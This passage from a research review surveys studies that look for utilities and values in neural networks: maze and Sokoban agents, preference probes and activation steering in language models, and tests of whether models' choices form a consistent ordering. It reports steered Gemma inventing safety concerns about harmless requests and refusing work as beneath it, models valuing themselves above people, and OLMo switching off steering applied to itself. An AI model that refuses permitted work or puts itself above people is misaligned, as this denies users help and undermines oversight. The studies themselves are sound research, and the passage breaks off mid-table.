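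A probe gives a number to any input, so the number alone is not evidence that the network represents a utility. It is evidence if it predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit the probe, and if changing the activations the probe reads changes the network's choices.

### The maze network

In an early study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals in a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese always lay somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right.

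The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close to the top right corner, few steps from the fork, and close to the fork in a straight line.

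Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues, much as shard theory would predict. Part of the pattern has a more ordinary explanation, since an agent with fixed desires for cheese and the corner and a dislike of delay would also favour cheese that is only a few steps away. The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain this way, because being close doesn't make cheese behind a wall quicker to reach. But this effect is also the least certain of the three. In a second batch of mazes, leaving it out of the model did not make the model less accurate.

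The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Eleven of these channels have high activations where the cheese is. To test what they do, the researchers ran the network on one maze while overwriting the eleven channels with activations from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

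The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, which often sent it to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for targets near the mouse's usual route to the top right. Moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests that the network has other circuits for finding cheese.

One objection is that such a channel may encode where the cheese is, which is more like a belief than a wish. Changing the address in a taxi driver's satnav changes where the driver goes, but not how much the driver wants the fare. Turner answered that any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that are not motivations, and that in this network a desire for cheese consists of a circuit that draws the mouse towards whatever spot a channel marks. That describes the whole circuit fairly, but on this account the channel is only the circuit's input.

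Another of the team's experiments supports the objection. The researchers measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activations, then subtracted that difference while the mouse moved through the maze. The mouse mostly stopped going for the cheese, but adding the difference did not change how often it went for the cheese. Strengthening a desire for cheese should have made the mouse go for it more often, whereas strengthening a signal that cheese is present should do little if the network already detects the cheese. The subtraction also worked in other mazes only when their cheese was in about the same place.

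The eleven channels therefore contain no rating of the cheese against the corner, as one would expect on Turner's account of values. But the researchers did not trace how the later layers turn a location into a move, so those layers could still contain a rating.

### Networks that learn to plan

The maze network has no memory and chooses each move afresh. A network that plans has to track several future moves and discard the bad ones, so it may be a better place to look for a rating.

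Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game. Before each move, its network runs the same three layers three times.

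Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

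They then tested whether the arrows influence the agent, using levels with a short route and a long one. Without steering, the agent takes the short route. The researchers steered the activations to erase the short route and mark the start of the long one. When they steered the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of trials when the route was its own path and 80.6% when it was a box's path. Steering with random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

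Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in a separately trained network of the same design. They found channels that each stand for movement in one direction. A high activation at a square means that a box there will move that way. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It activates squares next to the boxes and the targets.
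2. On each pass it extends these paths by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths for a box conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The last step compares numbers, and Taufeeque and colleagues liken the activations to a *Q*-function, which scores actions by the reward they should bring. The resemblance is only partial, because the activations do not reflect path length. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a true *Q*-function would give a longer path a lower score. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path's two ends meet sooner, and the network then suppresses the alternative. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

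An observer who fitted a utility function to this agent's moves would conclude that it prefers short routes. That describes its behaviour well enough, but the preference comes from the timing of the computation, and no stored number represents it. The network therefore only acts as if it ranked routes, but it also has a numerical strength for each path segment, and these strengths do cause its choices.

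Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal search. "Optimiser" may slightly overstate what the network does, because it tends to settle on a path that connects early, which is closer to Simon's satisficing than to a search for the highest-scoring plan. The result still supports the suspicion, which Turner's own planning code had already raised, that an agent can hardly plan without some way to compare plans.

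### A direction that predicts and changes choices

Agents in mazes and box puzzles can express few preferences. Language models can choose among thousands of different tasks, and researchers can examine their activations to test whether they rate those tasks on a single scale.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave two open-weight models pairs of tasks and had them choose which to complete. The tasks included maths problems, stories, everyday requests and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility for each task from these choices. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from a model's activations at the marker that ends the user's message, when the model has read a task but not yet begun to answer.

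On tasks the probe had never seen, its scores correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B. A correlation of 0.87 means the scores account for about three quarters of the variation in the utilities. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

A probe could predict a model's preferences just by recognising the type of task, since a model that likes fiction will tend to like any story. For comparison, the researchers trained a probe on a separate network that only encodes the content of text, and it predicted less well. They also used prompts such as "you adore cheese" to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. The probe's scores for tasks about cheese shifted with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95.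 In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated some activity. Out of 50 tasks, the task matching the activity had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma.

One test used a persona, a character the prompt tells the model to play. Researchers gave Gemma 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on the same topics, each with an answer already filled in. When Gemma played its default role as an assistant, the probe scored the harmless requests higher by 4.52 on average. When it played an evil character, the probe scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15. The probe on the text encoder did not reverse its ranking. However, in Qwen, and at an earlier point in Gemma's conversation, the gap between harmless and harmful scores shrank without changing sign.

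Gilg and colleagues then used steering to test whether the model uses the direction to choose, which the earlier evidence doesn't show. They added the direction to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. In 150 pairs, Gemma's probability of choosing a given task rose from about 1% when they steered against it to about 99% when they steered towards it. The largest change was only 6% of the typical size of the activations, and random directions of the same size had no effect. They chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory.

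These experiments also suggest that the model may rate the tasks as it reads them and record its choice at the end of the message, although the researchers call this evidence tentative. Steering works when applied to the words of the tasks in layers 17 to 26. Slightly later, in layers 28 to 34, the model seems to store its choice at the end-of-message marker. When the researchers took two prompts that listed the same tasks in opposite orders and copied the marker's activations from one into the other, the model's choice flipped in more than half of cases.

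The preference direction provides the kind of scale that Turner's candy shard lacked. It gives each task a real-number score, so it ranks all the tasks within one context, and changing the score changes the choice. This is evidence against the view that learned values generally work as separate pushes with no common measure. It is consistent with Turner's weaker claim that a value need not have an ordering.

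The probe result does not show that Gemma's choices are transitive, because the researchers gave each task a single number before training the probe, and single numbers cannot represent a cycle of preferences. The scores also apply to tasks the model might carry out, and nobody has shown that the direction ranks the states of the world those tasks would bring about.

### One scale or several

Other results from the same study look more like shards. The researchers removed the direction from the activations and had Gemma choose again. Its choices matched the original ones in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with matches in 75% to 96% of pairs. Raising or lowering the score can control the model's choice, but removing the score leaves its choices almost unchanged.

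Similarly, stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex shifted choices, but silencing it often did not. In both cases, this is probably because other parts of the system can perform the same function. Gilg and colleagues also raise the possibility that removing one direction out of 5,376 changes too little of the network to matter.

When the researchers removed the direction and trained a new probe on what was left, it predicted choices almost as well, and so did the probes that followed. But these later probes were much worse on topics outside their training data. The researchers think these probes pick up features of particular topics. This could mean that the model has many narrow preferences alongside a general one, or only that knowing the topic is enough to predict roughly how much the model likes it.

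The direction transfers imperfectly from one persona to another. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the default assistant and applied it to six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. This shows that the two personas share something, but the probe explains only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Steering transferred better, moving the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average across the six characters. It could also make the evil persona pick a helpful task.

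This resembles a candy agent that uses the same internal meter when hungry and when sated, with appetite changing each item's score. Such a meter would give the agent one ranking per context. It is less clear whether it would also rank candy while hungry against the book while sated, because each persona's utilities have their own arbitrary zero and unit.

Two failures limit how far these results generalise. Steering hardly worked in Qwen, the model whose choices the probe predicted best. In a pilot with ten pairs, the largest shift was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering did not help. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer with a single direction. The second failure came when the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt. The assistant's probe then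 had a correlation of −0.10 with the new character's utilities, which is close to zero, so a model can evidently acquire new preferences that the existing probe does not measure.

### Pushing the direction further

Turner objected to the activation reading because a value circuit's highest output would probably come from something other than the thing valued. Researchers can partly test this objection by using steering to raise the circuit's output directly and observing what the model does.

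Even small increases in a task's score can reach the limit of their effect on choices. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering its score could make Gemma choose the other task, but raising its score made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. They suggest this is because Gemma already rates most harmless tasks highly. The evil persona, which rates them lower, responded more to the same increase.

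Larger changes affected how the model behaved when it was not choosing between options. The researchers steered Gemma throughout its answers to open-ended prompts. At −5% of the typical activation size, it invented safety concerns about harmless requests, and when asked how willing it was to do a task on a scale of 1 to 10, it answered 0. At +5%, it answered 12, but it also asserted its own preferences and refused some work as beneath it. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such answers were.

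The model's behaviour at a high score depended on its persona. With the evil character, steering at +3% raised another language model's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.1 to 4.9. With the default assistant, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, however strongly the researchers steered. A higher score along the direction therefore doesn't produce a fixed outcome, which is a problem for attempts to infer an agent's goal from the circuit that expresses its preferences.

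Beyond this range, the model's answers became increasingly incoherent. When the researchers steered every token, at most 4% of answers were incoherent at strengths up to 5%, compared with 11% at a strength of 7% and 97% at a strength of 10%. At a strength of 10%, the score was very high, but the model completed no tasks, even those it would normally choose first.

This supports Turner's view that a high output from the circuit is different from success at what the circuit is for. Still, the breakdown alone is weak evidence, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a network. Turner's worry was also slightly different, since it concerned an agent that searches for situations in which its own circuit fires most strongly. Here the researchers applied the push, and Gemma could not seek or avoid a high score.

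### A signal for being on the right track

A network can contain a value estimate without using it to rank options. The critic's output in an actor-critic agent is one example. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something like a critic in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. They define value as the likelihood that the model's current approach will achieve its goal.

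Jiang and his co-authors had another model write 300 conversations in which a player edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the next paragraph after the player worked out the rule and compared Qwen's activations before and after the point where the text satisfied it. If a sentence had a dash in the middle, for example, they subtracted the average activation for the words before the dash from the average for the words after it. The average difference over all the conversations is the value axis.

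The axis measured something much broader than success in this game. On 455 problems from a mathematics competition, the model's activations lay further along the axis when the model was confident of its answer, and they moved back just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. In programming problems, the activations usually lay further along the axis for correct code than for a version with bugs or shuffled lines.

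Steering had matching effects. Moving the activations up the axis made Qwen backtrack less in its reasoning and write fewer comments in its programs. Moving them down made it express more doubt and explain at greater length. When asked whether unfinished solutions would reach the right answer, Qwen said "yes" more often if steered upwards, although the solutions were the same. An agent that set out to maximise this quantity could do so by becoming confident without good reason, which is another case where a higher activation reading doesn't mean more success.

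To see how the axis relates to preference, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a certain word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The preferred word had the highest value in 21% of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The effect also appeared in unrelated work. When asked to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered upwards.

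Training a preference raised the value of acting on it, but in most trials some other word still scored higher than the one the models had learned to pick. The increase occurred only when the word appeared in the model's own answer, not when it appeared in the user's list of options. Using steering to raise the value of an option in that list did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects confidence in what the model is doing, not how desirable an option is.

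The axis rates situations from hopeless to promising and affects whether the model persists or tries something else, but it doesn't determine which word the model prefers. The preference direction could likewise correlate with preference while having a different function in the network. Gilg and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point, since steering the words of an option changed which option Gemma chose.

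### Hidden valence and later choices

In the steering experiments on task choice, researchers altered the model's activations while it read the options. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) asked whether a good or bad state can affect a choice after the steering has stopped. They built a direction from the difference between a model's activations on passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and its activations on passages about negative states, such as dread and frustration.

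Each session used two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. Over twelve turns, the model wrote about its "present experience" in each zone six times. The researchers steered it during the turns about one zone but not the other. Then they switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. Models tended to choose a zone paired with positive steering and avoid one paired with negative steering.

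In a second experiment, Berg and Kaiser ruled out the obvious explanation that steering made the passages more cheerful or gloomy and the model then read its own descriptions. The model wrote all the passages without steering. They then fed it the same text again and steered it only while it processed the turns about one zone. A language model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them when it processes later text. The words were identical in every condition, so only these stored results could differ.

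The choice still shifted, and stronger steering shifted it more. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the steering had not simply made one zone more noticeable. They found a robust effect in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B, although Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's choices almost completely. The two studies used different directions and steered at different moments, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that emotional tone and task preference share one scale.

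Berg and Kaiser also tested whose state the model was responding to by rewriting the passages so that a woman called Maya visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits (ratios of 0.99 to 1.08). Steering during Maya's visits also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The steering seems to have made the model treat the zone itself as good or bad for anyone who might go there.

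That is closer to a rating of an option than to a memory of having felt well. The effect also depends on training. In OLMo-2-32B, it was nearly absent after initial training on text, larger after the model learned to imitate example answers, and close to its final size after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The direction hardly changed between these stages. A network can therefore represent good and bad long before that representation has much influence on what it chooses, and a probe alone would not show how much influence it has.

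The last experiment let OLMo-2-32B control its own steering. The researchers told the model that they were applying an "adjustment" but not what it did. After the model had written under the adjustment, they offered it one tool to apply the adjustment to its next answer and another to clear it. In later rounds they applied the adjustment by default, so the model had to act to remove it.

| Steering | How often the model removed it |
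|---|---|
| Full negative | about 35% of turns |
| Half negative | about 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random direction | about 7% |

The model was much less likely to turn positive steering on. When given the choice in an unsteered round, it did so in 13.5% of conversations after exposure to full positive steering and in 10% after no steering. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

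Of these experiments, this one comes closest to letting an agent maximise the output of its own value circuit, and the agent mostly did not do so. The test involved only one model, which had to infer what the tool did from its own writing. Negative steering may also have made its answers worse in ways that a model trained to be helpful would try to correct. But a model seeking the highest possible reading would have had as much reason to turn on positive steering as to turn off negative steering.

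## Tests of whether language models' choices form an ordering

Finding out whether a model's choices form an ordering requires examining the choices themselves, because Gilg and colleagues' probe results do not show this. The choices are easy to collect, since language models will answer thousands of questions about which of two things they prefer. It is harder to decide how much inconsistency to allow before concluding that the choices do not form an ordering, since a model may answer the same question differently each time.

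### Fitting a utility to inconsistent choices

Researchers usually record how often a model picks each option, then look for one score per option that reproduces these frequencies. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of taking option *i* over option *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*i* over *j*) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Suppose the hungry candy agent takes candy over the apple 73% of the time, and the apple over the book 73% of the time. A difference of 1 between two scores gives a probability of 73%, so scores of 2 for candy, 1 for the apple and 0 for the book fit both frequencies. These scores predict that the agent will take candy over the book 88% of the time. If it does, one utility function fits all three comparisons. If it takes candy over the book only 60% of the time, no scores fit all three frequencies exactly, and the best-fitting scores give 61%,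 61% and 72%.

An older model, due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes that the agent's rating of an option varies from one occasion to the next. The ratings of option *x* follow a bell curve with average μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, and the agent takes whichever option it rates higher at that moment:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If all the ratings vary equally, the two 73% frequencies imply that the agent takes candy over the book 89% of the time, almost the same as before.

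Both methods give scores for any set of choices. Suppose the agent took candy over the apple, the apple over the book and the book over candy, each 73% of the time. The best-fitting scores would all be equal and predict 50% for every pair. Researchers therefore check how well the scores predict choices left out of the fitting, or they count cycles like this one. If every choice were made by coin flip, a quarter of all sets of three options would be expected to form a cycle.

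### Cycles and capability

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave the model two descriptions at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only A or B. They presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers and fitted Thurstone's model to them.

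Cycles were rarer in larger models, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest. Larger models also had stronger preferences and answered more consistently when the wording changed. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". They also found values they considered shocking, such as models valuing themselves above people.

This is good evidence that large models' answers to such questions are far from random. It is weaker evidence of a complete ordering, because the prompt did not let a model decline to compare two outcomes. A model that always picked option A would choose each outcome 50% of the time once the researchers combined the two orders, so it would look indifferent even though it had not compared the outcomes.

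The answers also had no consequences for the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues instead made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose which of two questions to answer. In another, it chose between two pieces of professional work from different industries and began the one it picked. The researchers stopped this work after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this in advance.

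Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for any tendency to pick the first or second option. They report the scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 600 points means that the higher-scoring option wins 97% of the time. The gap between a model's most and least preferred kinds of question was typically larger than 600 points. Models tended to choose questions that involved explaining concepts. They tended to avoid questions that involved making ethical judgements or recommending products, and those where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

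The researchers let models write about anything, then composed questions that would call for similar text. Nearly all the models preferred this group of questions to every other group, and they usually chose these questions over ones people had asked on Quora. In another experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. For the same amount of text, they were more likely to choose the short version if the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

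As in the earlier study, more capable models had fewer cycles. For the questions, the correlation between a model's capability and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. Part of this came from weaker models that mostly picked an option by its position, and without the six most biased models the correlation was −0.60. For the professional tasks, the correlation after a similar exclusion was −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for testing whether the choices form an ordering, but less helpful for finding out whether more capable models have more consistent values, since those models may just be better at ignoring the order of a list.

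The design improves on asking models for opinions about things such as pet parrots. Wang and colleagues compare it to economic experiments that pay people according to their choices, which gives them a reason to choose honestly. The comparison assumes that it matters to a model which task it does, but the experiments do not establish this.

### One noisy ordering or several orderings

Both studies treat inconsistency as noise around a single ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. One of its four tasks used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The model had to say which of two people the car should sacrifice. The researchers compared every pair among 50 people, using four versions of the prompt and showing each pair in both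 orders.

If an agent has one score per option, and every score is subject to the same kind of independent noise, its choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: if it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. An agent that chose candy over an apple 73% of the time, the apple over a book 73% of the time, and candy over the book 60% of the time would violate this condition, even though it usually chose candy over each of the others.

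The models violated the condition more often than chance would produce in nearly every task. The violations persisted when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time. In that analysis, the average shortfall in the moral dilemmas was typically 3 to 9 percentage points larger than noise would produce. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

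Chawla and colleagues explain this as a mixture of orderings. Each time the model chooses, it draws one of several rankings at random and follows it, with some noise. The combined choices can then form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one, just as a group of voters' majority preferences can. They suggest that models may acquire different rankings from the millions of people who wrote their training text and from the annotators who rated their answers.

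The number of effective orderings measures how many rankings a model has, taking each ranking's weight into account. Two equally likely rankings count as 2 effective orderings, but two with weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
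| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mixture allowed at most five rankings, and in tests on artificial data the method was reliable only up to four, so the figures near 5 are best read as "several". The mixtures still generally predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

The results for city populations show that a model's choices can follow several orderings without reflecting several values. Asked only which of two American cities was larger, DeepSeek-R1 seems to have switched between a ranking that put Denver 41st out of 50 and two that put it third. This evidently came from confusion about Denver's size, but an observer who saw only the choices might have mistaken it for an inner conflict.

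The results do not rule out every kind of single ordering either. Chawla and colleagues list Thurstone's model among those they reject, but the rejection holds only if all the ratings vary equally. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own standard deviation. Suppose an agent's average ratings are 1.1 for candy, 1 for the apple and 0 for the book, with a standard deviation of 3 for candy and 0.1 for the other two. It chooses the apple over the book almost every time, candy over the book only 64% of the time, and candy over the apple 51% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though the agent has one average ranking and independent noise. Thurstone's model cannot produce cycles like the one with the athlete, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

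The mixture explanation also does not account for Gemma 4 31B's violations of the condition in the moral dilemmas. The best-fitting mixture for this model had only one ranking, and one ranking with that form of noise cannot produce real violations.

### Orderings that appear only in averages

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, came to a different conclusion about mixtures. They asked five widely used models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven moral principles. For example, a boy setting traps to kill stray cats violated physical care, and an American ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans violated loyalty. The researchers took the situations from an existing collection, which people had rated for severity, and divided them into six groups of seven, from more to less severe.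 They presented every pair within a group in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices, 12 for each model.

They did not need to ask each question many times. They read the probabilities that a model gave to the answers "1" and "2" before it wrote anything, and tested each set of choices in three ways:

- A single ordering fits if the model favours the higher-ranked situation at least half the time in every pair. This held in 36 of the 60 sets.
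- A single ordering fits decisively if the figure is at least 90% in every pair. This held in 8 sets, and 6 of them came from GPT-5.2.
- A mixture fits if some combination of orderings, in any proportions, gives exactly the observed probabilities. This held in 13 sets.

The models passed the first test in 36 of 60 sets, far more than chance would produce, though Wasson and colleagues emphasise how often the models failed. The seven situations in each set make 21 pairs, and only 0.24% of the possible patterns of winners are free of cycles. A model that flipped a coin once for each pair would be expected to pass in fewer than one set out of 60.

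The orderings were fragile, however. In 26 of 30 cases, presenting the same pairs in reverse order gave a different ranking or none. In one of Grok's sets, the violation of physical care fell from the worst of the seven to the second least bad. A preference for whichever situation comes first can even create an ordering. If every pair lists its items in the order candy, apple, book, a model that always picks the first option will rank them in that order, and reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking.

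The researchers then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies of moral judgement do. Four of the five models passed both the test for a single ordering and the test for a mixture, and their rankings were nearly the same. All four ranked violations of physical care first and those of loyalty last, much as most people do. But the rankings did not match those of the individual sets. Gemini's average fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did.

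Averaging an agent's choices over the two orders in which options are presented can make them fit a mixture of rankings, even when the choices in each order do not. Suppose that in one order an agent always takes candy over an apple and the apple over a book, but takes candy over the book only half the time. No mixture can produce these choices, because if every ranking the agent might draw puts candy above the apple and the apple above the book, every ranking must also put candy above the book. Suppose that in the other order the agent always takes the book over the apple and the apple over candy, but again splits evenly between candy and the book. No mixture can produce these choices either. The average of the two orders is 50% for every pair, which fits a mixture perfectly because the agent no longer seems to prefer anything.

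Averaging can therefore create a mixture where there was none, but it cannot remove one, since combining two mixtures gives another mixture. It can also lose a single ordering even when every set has one, so the average is a poor guide to the individual sets.

### Why the two studies disagree about mixtures

The tests measure different things, as a few patterns of choice among three items show.

| Candy over apple | Apple over book | Candy over book | Majority ordering | One ordering with equal noise | Mixture |
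|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | yes | yes | yes |
| 73% | 73% | 60% | yes | no | yes |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | no | no | yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | yes | no | no |
| 73% | 73% | 27% | no | no | no |

Chawla and colleagues rejected the hypothesis in the fifth column for nearly all their data. Wasson and colleagues found that the weaker condition in the fourth column held for 36 of 60 sets. The same model can show both results, as in the second row.

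On mixtures, Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict choices better than one, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture fits exactly. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking without fitting exactly. A model can also fail the exact test by a small margin. For example, if it takes A over B and B over C 99% of the time each, a mixture requires it to take A over C at least 98% of the time. If it does so only 95% of the time, it fails the test for a mixture, although it passes the test for a decisive single ordering.

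How the researchers collected the choices probably matters too. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to choices pooled over four prompts and both orders, and pooling can create a mixture even if there is none within any single prompt and order. They checked that violations of the single-ordering condition persisted within each prompt and order, but this does not show that the same mixture would persist. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately.

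The two studies also used different models and tasks. Chawla and colleagues asked open-weight models with at most 35 billion parameters to choose whom to sacrifice, and some of these models reasoned before they answered. Wasson and colleagues asked mostly larger commercial models, with reasoning switched off, to judge wrongdoing. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same choices, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

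The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases of a mixture of orderings, because each draw of the noise puts the options in some order. At most 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets could therefore match either model exactly, even though 36 had a majority ordering. This means that a ranking of a language model's options can be sound even when the distances between its fitted scores are not.

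### Distances, menus and cues

Those distances matter to anyone who wants to know how much more a model values one thing than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested them in dollars in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels: the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to find it exactly as good as another.

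Suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $400 for flight A and $340 for flight B. The flights cost $300 and $280, so A is worth $100 more than its price and B is worth $60 more. B would therefore have to become $40 cheaper to be as good a deal as A. If the model answers that a $15 cut would be enough, no set of dollar values fits all its answers, even though they all rank A above B.

Answers to the two kinds of question differed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%. The dollar values that best fitted all the answers left a typical error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

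The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results do not directly measure the models' own. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people's stated prices are known to depend on how the question is worded. But one would expect this pattern if the models had a fairly stable ranking without a stable scale behind it.

Economists found the same pattern when they asked models to choose for themselves. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. No model preferred a portfolio that was worse on both counts. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, the models scored between 0.86 and 1.

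The researchers then added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the others. If each option's probability is proportional to e^θ, as in the Bradley–Terry model, adding this portfolio should not change the odds between the original two, but it usually did. On a scale where 1 means that the odds stay the same, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The order of the original two was fairly stable, but the strength of the preference changed.

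Buchanan and Foster also fitted a simple utility function, *V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Every model was risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. This range is wide enough to change decisions. With a β of 0.003, a model would choose a portfolio with a return of 18% and a standard deviation of 40% (utility 12.2) over one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% (utility 4.6). With a β of 0.011, it would choose the safer portfolio, because the utilities fall to −3.2 and 3.6 respectively.

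This utility function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' preferences. It is an as-if utility for portfolios with two stated attributes, after correcting for the order of the options. The researchers could also train a model to have a particular value of β, which makes the function a useful description of the model's behaviour in this task but does not show that the model computed such a function before the training.

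A few words of context can change which product a model chooses from the same options. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) compared cues that suggested pleasure with cues that suggested practical use. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose a premium product after a pleasure cue. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card instead of a current account had the smallest. One can count the cue as part of the outcome, as with the candy agent's hunger, because a treat is different from a routine purchase. That is harder to defend for the gift card, which buys the same product.

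### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a utility fitted to a language model's choices between outcomes predicts what the model will work for. They first had each of seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people of one nationality or another, and fitted a utility to its choices with Thurstone's model. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, which is an excellent fit by the usual standard.

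The researchers then entered each model in an imaginary competition. It had to write an essay, a summary of a grant proposal or a report on a technical failure, or translate a text from Chinese. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. In one version this outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two pieces of work without being told which outcome was tied to each.

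| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won | Clear improvements, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 |
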